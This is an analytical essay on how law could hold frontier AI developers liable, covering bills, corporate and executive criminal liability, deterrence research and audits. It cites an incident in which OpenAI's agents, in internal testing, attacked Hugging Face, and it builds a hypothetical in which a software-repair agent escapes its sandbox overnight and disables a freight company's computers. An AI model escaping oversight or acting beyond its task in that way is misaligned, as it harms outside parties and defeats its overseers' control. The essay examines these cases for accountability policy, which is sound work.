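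The Los Angeles Times described the bill's odds as long in a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes strict federal oversight. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

### A crime of defying the regulator

In December 2024, a group of U.S. senators proposed a much narrower offence in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to test whether the models increased the risk of biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber attacks, and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The head of the office could then have reviewed a model for up to 90 days and prohibited its release if the developer had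 not reduced those risks enough. The developer could have asked for another review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. For other breaches, such as failing to submit the test results, the office could have imposed a civil fine of up to $1 million a day. Because the office itself would have imposed those fines, a company might have challenged them under *Jarkesy*.

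This design avoids most problems of vagueness and intent. The developer would have had a written order naming the model and giving reasons, so nobody could plausibly claim to have released it by mistake. But the crime would not have covered anything done before the order. If the imagined developer's manager deleted the failed test and this led the office to approve the model, releasing it would have been legal under this clause. The office could have fined the company, and after 50 days at the maximum rate the fine would have equalled the $50 million gain. Prosecutors could also have charged the manager with lying to the federal government, which is already a crime.

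The offence also covered only models that a developer made available to outsiders. It would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its agents internally. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, two weeks after the senators introduced it.

### Audits, blocked releases and a federal judge

Other federal proposals would rely mainly on audits, civil orders or courts. In the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are promoting the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which resembles the state laws. It would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an independent auditor each year. The largest would also need an assessment by a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

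The FRONTIER Act would fill two of the gaps in California's law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes giving someone help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, so the imagined developer's missing test would probably be relevant. The Act also treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone dies or is injured, so the Hugging Face intrusion would very likely have qualified.

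The licensed verifiers could also produce evidence of fault. If a model that a verifier had approved later proved too dangerous, the verifier could lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to record every weakness they found, and a prosecutor could use those records to show that managers knew about the danger. Under the bill, state attorneys general could receive reports and referrals on request, so a federal assessment could also lead to a state case.

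The bill's standard for acceptable risk would work badly as a criminal standard. A developer would have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, given how likely and how large each was. Two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a manager should not go to prison for relying on one whose view the jury rejected. An auditor can instead discuss the assessment with the company and ask for improvements.

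Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

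Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would require a court order to halt a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek the order, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft requires developers to test models and report major incidents, but Baker Botts' summary mentions no fines or prison terms.

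The sequence matters because courts take time. Suppose the government and a developer spend four months arguing about whether a model is safe. Under the Senate draft, the model would normally stay off the market during that time, whereas under Anthropic's it could stay in use unless the judge issued a temporary order. Anthropic's version protects companies better against a mistaken or politically motivated official. But the government would find it hard to act on a warning like the Hugging Face attack, which caused well under $1 billion in damage, because it would have to persuade a judge that something far worse was coming soon.

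Under any of these designs, if developers had to send their safety reports to a federal agency, knowingly lying in one would be a federal crime, even if the AI bill had no criminal clause. This would be a considerable advantage over the reports that states now require.

| Proposal | Main means of enforcement | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Charters and shutdown orders; up to 20 years in prison; forfeiture | In committee |
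| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, yearly audits, licensed verifiers | House bill of July 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Government blocks a release; company can sue | No published text in mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce asks a federal judge to halt a model | Private draft in early November |
| 2024 Act | Ban on releasing a model; up to 10 years for defying it; daily fines | Lapsed in January 2025 |

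The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any pending bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Three ways to make a company guilty

Most of these bills would punish a company for breaking a specific rule. Prosecutors would still struggle to convict a developer that followed every rule but whose AI did serious damage, because a company's guilt normally depends on a guilty employee. Florida's attorney general and two legal scholars have suggested ways around this problem.

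Suppose a developer is testing an agent that repairs software. The developer's written safety plan requires a sandbox, automatic alerts and a human reviewer who can stop the test. The reviewer works only during the day, and the developer states in the plan that it intends to hire a second one for the night. Before the second reviewer is hired, the agent escapes at 2 a.m. and disables the computers of a freight company, which loses $10 million. Nobody told the agent to do this, and the alerts go unread until morning.

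**Florida's proposal.** In September, Attorney General Uthmeier proposed punishing companies whose chatbots engage in crimes. To enact this, the legislature would have to decide what it means for software to engage in a crime, because most crimes require a state of mind. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk contains a possible answer, since it refers to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if an individual had committed it. Florida could similarly ask whether a human who disabled the freight company's computers on purpose would be guilty.

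If that were enough, the developer would be guilty no matter how good its precautions were. If the law also required proof that the company was reckless, prosecutors would point to the plan's note about the missing night reviewer. The developer could object that an agent that repairs software is not a chatbot. Florida's next regular legislative session begins in March 2027, so lawmakers have time to settle these questions.

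**The AI as an employee.** Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor, thinks it is outdated to assume that a company can act only through people. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes his proposal to treat an AI's conduct as the company's own if the company controls the AI and benefits from what it does. A court would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Existing corporate criminal law could then apply to software as it does to staff, and companies would no longer reduce their criminal risk by replacing people with AI agents.

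The freight case would be weak under this proposal. The developer chose the agent's task and ran the agent for its own benefit, but it had lost control of the agent by the time the damage happened, and it gained nothing from the damage. There was also only one incident. A court could more easily infer that the company had accepted the result if its agents had escaped and disabled outside computers on five earlier nights.

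Slabe, a research fellow and former lawyer, calls the proposal elegant but prefers a new offence. He objects that the quality of a company's safeguards would not affect its guilt, and that a pattern may be hard and expensive to prove. Prosecutors would also have to fit the AI's behaviour into a crime written for humans. His objection about safeguards is a little too strong, because American prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and judges can consider it at sentencing. But a careful company would have to rely on their discretion.

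**Failure to prevent harm.** Slabe's own proposal is a failure-to-prevent offence, which punishes a company for not stopping a harm unless it proves that its precautions were reasonable. Britain has used this structure for bribery, tax evasion and, under a 2023 law, fraud. For the fraud offence, prosecutors must prove that someone associated with a large organisation committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

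For AI, prosecutors would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute
- the company developed and deployed the system

Prosecutors would not have to show that the AI or any employee knew or intended anything. Deployment would include internal use, so it would cover tests like OpenAI's. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

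The British offence begins with a human being's crime, such as an employee's fraud, whereas Slabe's begins with harm that may not be a crime by anyone. He regards this as an advantage because the prosecutor need not decide whether an agent "stole" something. It also means that the offence's scope depends largely on the threshold for harm. The freight case would qualify if Congress set the threshold at $5 million, but not if it chose $50 million.

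The developer's guilt would then depend on whether it was reasonable to leave the agent unwatched at night. One way to judge that is a test that American courts sometimes use in negligence cases, which compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Write *B* for the cost of the precaution, *P* for the probability of an accident without it and *L* for the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

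*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a night reviewer would cost $600,000 a year and would reliably stop the agent in time to prevent a $10 million loss. The developer should have hired one if the yearly chance of such an accident was above 6%. At 10%, the expected loss is $1 million a year and the omission looks unreasonable, while at 5% it is $500,000 and the developer has a defence. But nobody can measure the probability that precisely for a new kind of agent, so a jury would have to choose between experts' estimates.

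| Proposal | Do the safeguards affect guilt? | Likely result in the freight case |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, if the AI's conduct is enough | No | Guilty, if the law covers this agent |
| Florida, if the company must be reckless | Yes | Depends on what managers thought about the missing reviewer |
| Diamantis | No | Probably not guilty after one incident |
| Slabe | Yes, and the company must prove they were reasonable | Guilty if the harm passes the threshold and the jury thinks the night gap unreasonable |

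### Careful companies and the burden of proof

Slabe's offence would make a defendant prove its innocence on the most important question. American prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a legislature could evade that rule by renaming an element a defence. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let New York require a murder defendant to prove that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance, but it warned that the Constitution limits how far legislatures can shift the burden of proof. A court might uphold Slabe's offence because a company can't go to prison and prosecutors would still have to prove that the company caused serious harm.

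Slabe answers that the company should have the burden of proving its precautions because it has the evidence about them. That is a good reason to make the company produce its test plans and staffing records, but a weaker reason to convict it when the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. Congress could instead require the company only to present some evidence that it took reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would then have to prove that it had not. The law would be easier to defend, though prosecutors would win fewer cases.

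He also cites a federal law that makes it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, under which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. The law shows that Congress is willing to punish a company for poor precautions even when its own staff did not launder the money. But it doesn't support reversing the burden of proof, because prosecutors must prove that the failure was wilful.

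A careful company may also fear that its precautions will look inadequate in hindsight. A British case shows that this fear is reasonable. Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, discovered that its managing director had bribed someone to win contracts, and reported the matter to the police. The firm argued that its general policies requiring honesty were enough for a company of its size, but in 2018 a jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery. The judge imposed no penalty because the firm was dormant by then, but other companies could see that reporting the bribery had led to a conviction.

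Slabe replies that a developer that takes safety seriously would have little to worry about, and that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions. The first claim holds only if companies know in advance what a court will accept. The British government publishes guidance on reasonable procedures, and an AI regulator could do the same, though guidance written this year might be useless for next year's agents. The law could also count a recent assessment by a licensed verifier in the company's favour. That should not give complete protection, because the freight developer's managers could then commission a favourable assessment and ignore the missing reviewer.

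Some critics argue instead that a defence is too generous. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, compares frontier development to keeping wild animals and would make developers pay for the damage they cause however careful they were. Slabe thinks this may be right for compensation but opposes it for serious crimes, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. He would accept liability without fault for minor regulatory breaches such as a missed reporting deadline.

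The freight company needs compensation, and it would probably get more from a civil suit than from a prosecution. But a victim may choose not to sue. Hugging Face instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational decision for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. After he wrote, California sued OpenAI in November, which shows that a state can bring a civil case when the victim does not. A new crime would therefore mainly add public condemnation, along with court-supervised probation.

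### When executives answer for the company

Slabe's offence would apply to companies, but American law already has a way to convict senior executives of breaches they did not take part in or know about. It began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), about a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them and shipped some with false labels. The jury could not agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that customers could not protect themselves against bad drugs, so Congress could place the burden on people with a responsible share in the business.

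The Court developed the rule in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. After a warning from the Food and Drug Administration about rodents in a warehouse, he asked his staff to deal with the problem, but inspectors still found rodents when they returned. Prosecutors had to show that Park had the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to do so. Delegating the job was not enough, because an earlier warning about another warehouse had already given him reason to doubt the people he relied on. The trial court fined him $250.

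A similar rule in an AI law could make the chief executive of the developer liable for leaving a failed test out of the report, even if she never saw the report, because she could have required a second person to check it. A safety director who could only recommend delaying a release would have a better defence, because liability would depend more on the power to prevent the breach than on job title.

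Prosecutors cannot apply the rule to every offence. Dotterweich and Park broke a food and drug law that requires no fault and makes a first offence a misdemeanour, with at most a year in prison. If an AI statute required recklessness, as the Sanders and Casar bill would, prosecutors would have to prove that the executive herself was reckless. Courts are also reluctant to interpret a statute as creating a serious crime that requires no guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man faced up to 10 years in prison for possessing an unregistered machine gun. The Supreme Court required proof that he knew the gun had the features that made it a machine gun.

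Even a short prison sentence is controversial when prosecutors have not proved that the defendant knew about the violation. In 2010 eggs from an Iowa company caused a large salmonella outbreak. The owner, Austin DeCoster, and his son Peter pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the sentences two to one in 2016. One judge in the majority stressed that the DeCosters had been negligent, which suggests that a prison sentence for a blameless executive might not survive an appeal.

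Lawmakers who want longer sentences could require proof of negligence instead. Slabe worked on Australian workplace manslaughter laws, under which an officer whose negligence causes a worker's death can go to prison for up to 25 years. These laws allow a heavier penalty than the American rule, but prosecutors must prove both a personal failing and a death.

AI companies could argue that either kind of law would deter good people from taking senior safety jobs, or would make executives keep quiet after an accident. Food and drug companies have recruited executives under the *Dotterweich* rule for more than 80 years, so moderate penalties do not make such jobs impossible to fill. An AI executive may still have more to fear, because methods for controlling agents are far less reliable than methods for keeping rats out of a warehouse. The defence of powerlessness would therefore matter more to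 her. A court would have to decide whether it covers a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent, or only one that she lacked the authority to stop.

The concern about silence after an accident is harder to answer, since an individual who faces prosecution can refuse to speak. But liability based on authority, unlike liability based on knowledge, gives an executive a reason to ask about failed tests, because she cannot escape it by making sure that nobody tells her about them.

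## How companies respond to inspections, fines and the threat of prosecution

Proposals to inspect, fine or prosecute AI developers depend on predictions about how companies will react, and no known study has tested such predictions on AI companies. The best evidence comes from workplaces, paper mills and aviation, where regulators have decades of experience with inspections and penalties.

### Inspections

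The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators often visit workplaces that have just had a serious accident, and injuries usually fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that were not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, and that inspected companies were no more likely to close or cut jobs.

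The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the regulator's draw, so they built their own comparison group. The Department of Labor therefore rated the study's evidence only "moderate". The companies were also small, with an average of 34 employees, and each had a single site.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran among 13,251 hazardous workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, workplaces that OSHA selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the next few years. Inspectors did not reach all of them, and the estimated reduction at those they visited was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about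 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

The second study is larger and better designed, and it found a much smaller effect. Record-keeping may explain part of the gap. Levine had warned that companies often start recording more of their injuries after an inspection, which makes inspections look less useful than they are. The first study avoided this problem by using insurance claims, while the second used OSHA's data. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, because a developer that reported twice as many incidents after an inspection might have become more dangerous or might just be reporting incidents it would previously have left out.

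### Publicity and fines

Enforcement can also change how uninspected companies behave. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Companies just above the cutoff were probably much like those just below it, except for the publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the cutoff to measure the publicity's effect. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had fewer injuries and 73% fewer violations.

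Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That figure depends heavily on how he made the comparison, since his 2017 draft gave "at least 40". The effect appeared only where unions were strong, probably because workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that coverage in local newspapers also strengthened the effect.

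Fines also deter companies that were not fined. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. One additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because they concluded that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine.

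These fines were not imposed at random, and only 8 of the 23 authorities in the study imposed any. Only about 2% of mills broke their limits in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would lower the rate to about 0.7%.

The data came from the mills' own monthly reports, so pollution could have appeared to fall after a fine only because managers had started lying. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present, and found no sign that they did. They also note that the company paid civil fines for pollution, while employees could go to prison for deliberately falsifying a report. The study cannot show how much the threat of prison helped keep the reports honest, but regulators could not have relied on them if managers had been able to lie without risking punishment.

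### Prosecution

The evidence on criminal punishment is weaker. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) gathered 265 studies of how legal measures affect corporate offending, including civil and regulatory breaches. They could calculate 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

Punitive sanctions alone had no consistent effect on offending by companies or individuals, but combining different kinds of measures had a small effect. The correlation between combined measures and offending was about 0.1, so differences in enforcement accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in offending. The studies behind this figure looked at a single period, so they cannot establish that the enforcement came before the offending.

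Punishment may still work, since most of the averages in Simpson and colleagues' review rested on fewer than ten studies, many with poor methods. But the less rigorous studies tended to find stronger effects, so better research might not produce more encouraging results. Simpson and colleagues also grouped sanctions by whether they were punitive, not by whether they were criminal, so lawmakers can't use the review to judge whether adding prison to a fine would help.

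*What works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and Rorie, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure that deterred companies, though not consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues saw a parallel with responsive regulation, the theory behind the enforcement pyramid, which also relies on a mixture of measures. They published a plan for an updated review in 2020 but do not appear to have completed it.

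In the working paper *Crime and Punishment*, Shirley (2023) asked whether a conviction changes a company more than an agreement that avoids one. She studied listed American companies that settled federal prosecutions between 2003 and 2018. Some pleaded guilty, while others signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors drop the matter if the company keeps its promises, usually to reform its controls.

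Companies with agreements were less likely than convicted companies to be prosecuted again or to face SEC action over their accounts, but more likely to break other regulations. They may have reformed only what prosecutors were watching. Prosecutors may also have offered agreements to companies that were already less likely to commit another crime. Shirley cites research that fits the first explanation, which found that companies committed fewer regulatory violations while they had an independent monitor and more after the monitor left.

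Public Citizen, an advocacy group, counts repeat offenders in about 15% of leniency agreements in *Enforcement Uptick* and considers this evidence that the agreements deter poorly. That is hard to judge without the same figure for guilty pleas. Prosecutors charge individuals in only 27% of cases that end in leniency agreements, according to *Jobs and Punishment*, so the studies show little about what happens when managers expect to go to prison themselves.

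None of this research counts the companies that obeyed the law because they feared prosecution. This deterrence may be the most important effect of criminal law, and it is the hardest to measure.

### Protected reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning reached only United's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

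A pilot who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the pilot's name from the record and returns a dated slip as proof of the report. The FAA may not use the report against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the pilot reported the mistake within 10 days and meets the other conditions.

Denmark took a similar approach with air traffic controllers in 2001. Until then, a controller who reported that two aircraft had come too close risked punishment and unwelcome press attention. A new law made reports compulsory and confidential, and protected people who reported promptly. According to Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after.

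Danish airspace cannot have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so controllers must previously have left most incidents unreported. But the law changed several things at once, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from the protection against punishment. They also measure controllers' willingness to report rather than safety, and the reports could prevent accidents only if somebody acted on them.

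Each system withdraws its protection in serious cases.

| System | Protection | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| NASA reports, United States | FAA cannot use the report and waives the penalty | Accidents, crimes, deliberate breaches, lack of competence, an FAA violation in the previous five years |
| Danish law of 2001 | No punishment for incidents reported within 72 hours | Accidents, sabotage, negligence due to alcohol or drugs |
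| EU Regulation 376/2014 | No proceedings over unintended breaches that authorities know of only from a required or voluntary report; no retaliation by employers | Wilful misconduct; severe disregard of an obvious risk |

The EU rule also leaves national criminal law in force, so a prosecutor in a member state may still be able to bring charges over a mistake that the aviation regulator cannot punish. An employee who knows this may hesitate to report a mistake, especially if someone was hurt.

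### When protection shelters a company

Protection can let people escape the consequences of serious wrongdoing, and this danger is greater when it covers a company, as Southwest Airlines showed in 2007. The FAA also invites airlines to disclose their own breaches, and usually does not fine an airline that has stopped the breach and corrects its cause. That March, Southwest disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s.

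An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let Southwest keep flying the aircraft while it caught up on inspections. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights, and six of the planes turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

The disclosure programme already required airlines to stop a breach at once, so the problem was an official who did not enforce this rule. A regulator that deals with the same company every week runs the same risk. A second official who does not work with the company could check that the breach has ended before the regulator promises not to impose a fine.

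### Confessing to the Justice Department

The Justice Department makes companies a similar offer for crimes. Leniency in cartel cases depends on rivals racing to report, but this offer is also open to a company that acted alone. Under the May 2025 version of the Criminal Division's policy, prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and corrects the problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as severe harm or a similar recent offence. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims.

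A company that reports in good faith but misses one of the conditions can generally get a non-prosecution agreement and 75% off the bottom of the fine range. A report normally counts as voluntary only if the company makes it before it faces an imminent threat of exposure. But if an employee reports the misconduct both internally and to the government, the company can still qualify by disclosing within 120 days of the internal report, even if the employee went to the government first.

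The policy is less generous than it looks. Suppose the imagined developer's missing test result were a federal crime, and that by disclosing it the company would forfeit its $50 million gain but pay no fine. With a 20% chance of detection, disclosure would be cheaper than silence only if the total penalty exceeded $250 million, the same threshold as in the deterrence condition. A company that found the breach worth committing will therefore also find it worth hiding, unless something has changed, such as the chance of detection.

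Two common changes can make disclosure worthwhile. Senior managers may discover a breach they did not choose to commit, such as an employee deleting a result to meet a deadline, or the risk of exposure may rise. If a manager's colleague threatened to go to the authorities and the chance of detection rose to 60%, disclosure would be cheaper than silence once the penalty exceeded about $83 million. Protecting whistleblowers may therefore lead more companies to confess than a larger discount for disclosure would.

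Nobody yet knows how much the 2025 policy has changed companies' behaviour. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year End Update* (2026) counted 74 public corporate resolutions by the department in 2025, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. The law firm considers it too early for a full assessment, because criminal investigations take years and always slow when the administration changes. The count also mixes guilty pleas with agreements and published decisions not to prosecute, and leaves out companies that considered confessing and decided against it.

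### What could carry over to AI developers

The workplace studies covered thousands of businesses, many of them small. Frontier developers are few, rich and already in regular contact with governments. They also control most of the records that would show whether they had broken a rule. Because of these differences, some of the studies' results should apply less well than others to frontier developers.

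A safety inspector may notice a hazard that the owner of a small factory has missed, but an AI inspector is less likely to know more about a model than the people who built it. Inspections of AI developers would therefore be useful mainly for checking whether a company had hidden something. Because there are so few developers, a regulator could visit all of them and choose at random which records to examine.

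Suppose the regulator has the developer's list of twelve planned tests and, after receiving each report, picks three of the tests at random and demands their complete logs. It would have a 25% chance of catching the deleted result, so a penalty above $200 million would deter the deletion. If it checked six tests, the chance would rise to 50% and a penalty above $100 million would be enough. Random checks would also let the regulator estimate how often reports are wrong, which it could not learn by comparing five or ten companies. But the checks would work only if the company could not alter the logs before handing them over.

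AI developers would probably learn from each other's fines, as mills did. They watch each other closely, and all of them would hear of a fine within hours. They would also notice its size, so a small fine could lead them to conclude that breaking the rule costs little.

OSHA's press releases told people about companies that rarely made the news. Frontier developers are in the news every day, so publicizing a well-known incident would probably change little. Revealing one the public didn't know about could matter more, as when California learned of dozens of OpenAI incidents that the company had not made public. Most AI researchers are not in unions, but they are hard to replace, which could give them similar power to demand changes.

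Removing penalties may do less to make companies report safety incidents than to make individuals report them. An air traffic controller gains nothing from a near miss and hides it mainly to avoid punishment, so removing that threat removes most of the reason for secrecy. An engineer who reports that an AI agent escaped from a test is in much the same position. Her employer may also want to protect a release date or a stock market listing, and would still have that motive without the threat of a fine.

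Radar and flight recorders can also reveal what a pilot or controller leaves out. Outsiders usually have no independent record of what happened on an AI developer's computers, so it is easier to justify protecting employees who report than protecting the company itself.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits, so openness is in the developer's own interest. They draw on nuclear power, aviation, health care and cybersecurity, not on measurements of AI companies. Their argument is persuasive for a developer that finds a problem and fixes it. But a developer that documents a failed test and releases the model anyway has created strong evidence for a prosecutor, and its lawyers may advise it to write less down.

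### Protection tied to an audit

Regular audits could reveal problems that a developer would rather not report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to developers' confidential records, models and staff. The audits would cover systems a company uses only internally, so they would include tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

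Brundage and colleagues also recommend a "safe harbor" that would legally protect auditors and outside researchers who test in good faith, disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Without it, an auditor might refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear that the developer would sue. They do not propose immunity for developers for the violations that an audit uncovers, and they warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable for harm.

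A legislature could add a separate protection for developers, borrowing its conditions from aviation and the Justice Department. For instance, the regulator could waive the fine if the company:

- reported the breach within days of discovering it
- preserved and handed over the complete logs
- stopped using the affected model in the risky way until it had fixed the problem
- had not approved the breach or lied about it

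In the case of the deleted test result, the company could keep this protection if its other managers discovered the deletion and reported it promptly. The manager who deleted the result could not keep the protection, because he acted deliberately. The regulator could still order a repair, and victims could still sue.

Regulators will find it difficult to verify that the company has disclosed everything. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can rule out significant deception only at the highest, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, a regulator should grant the protection provisionally and withdraw it if hidden records later emerge.
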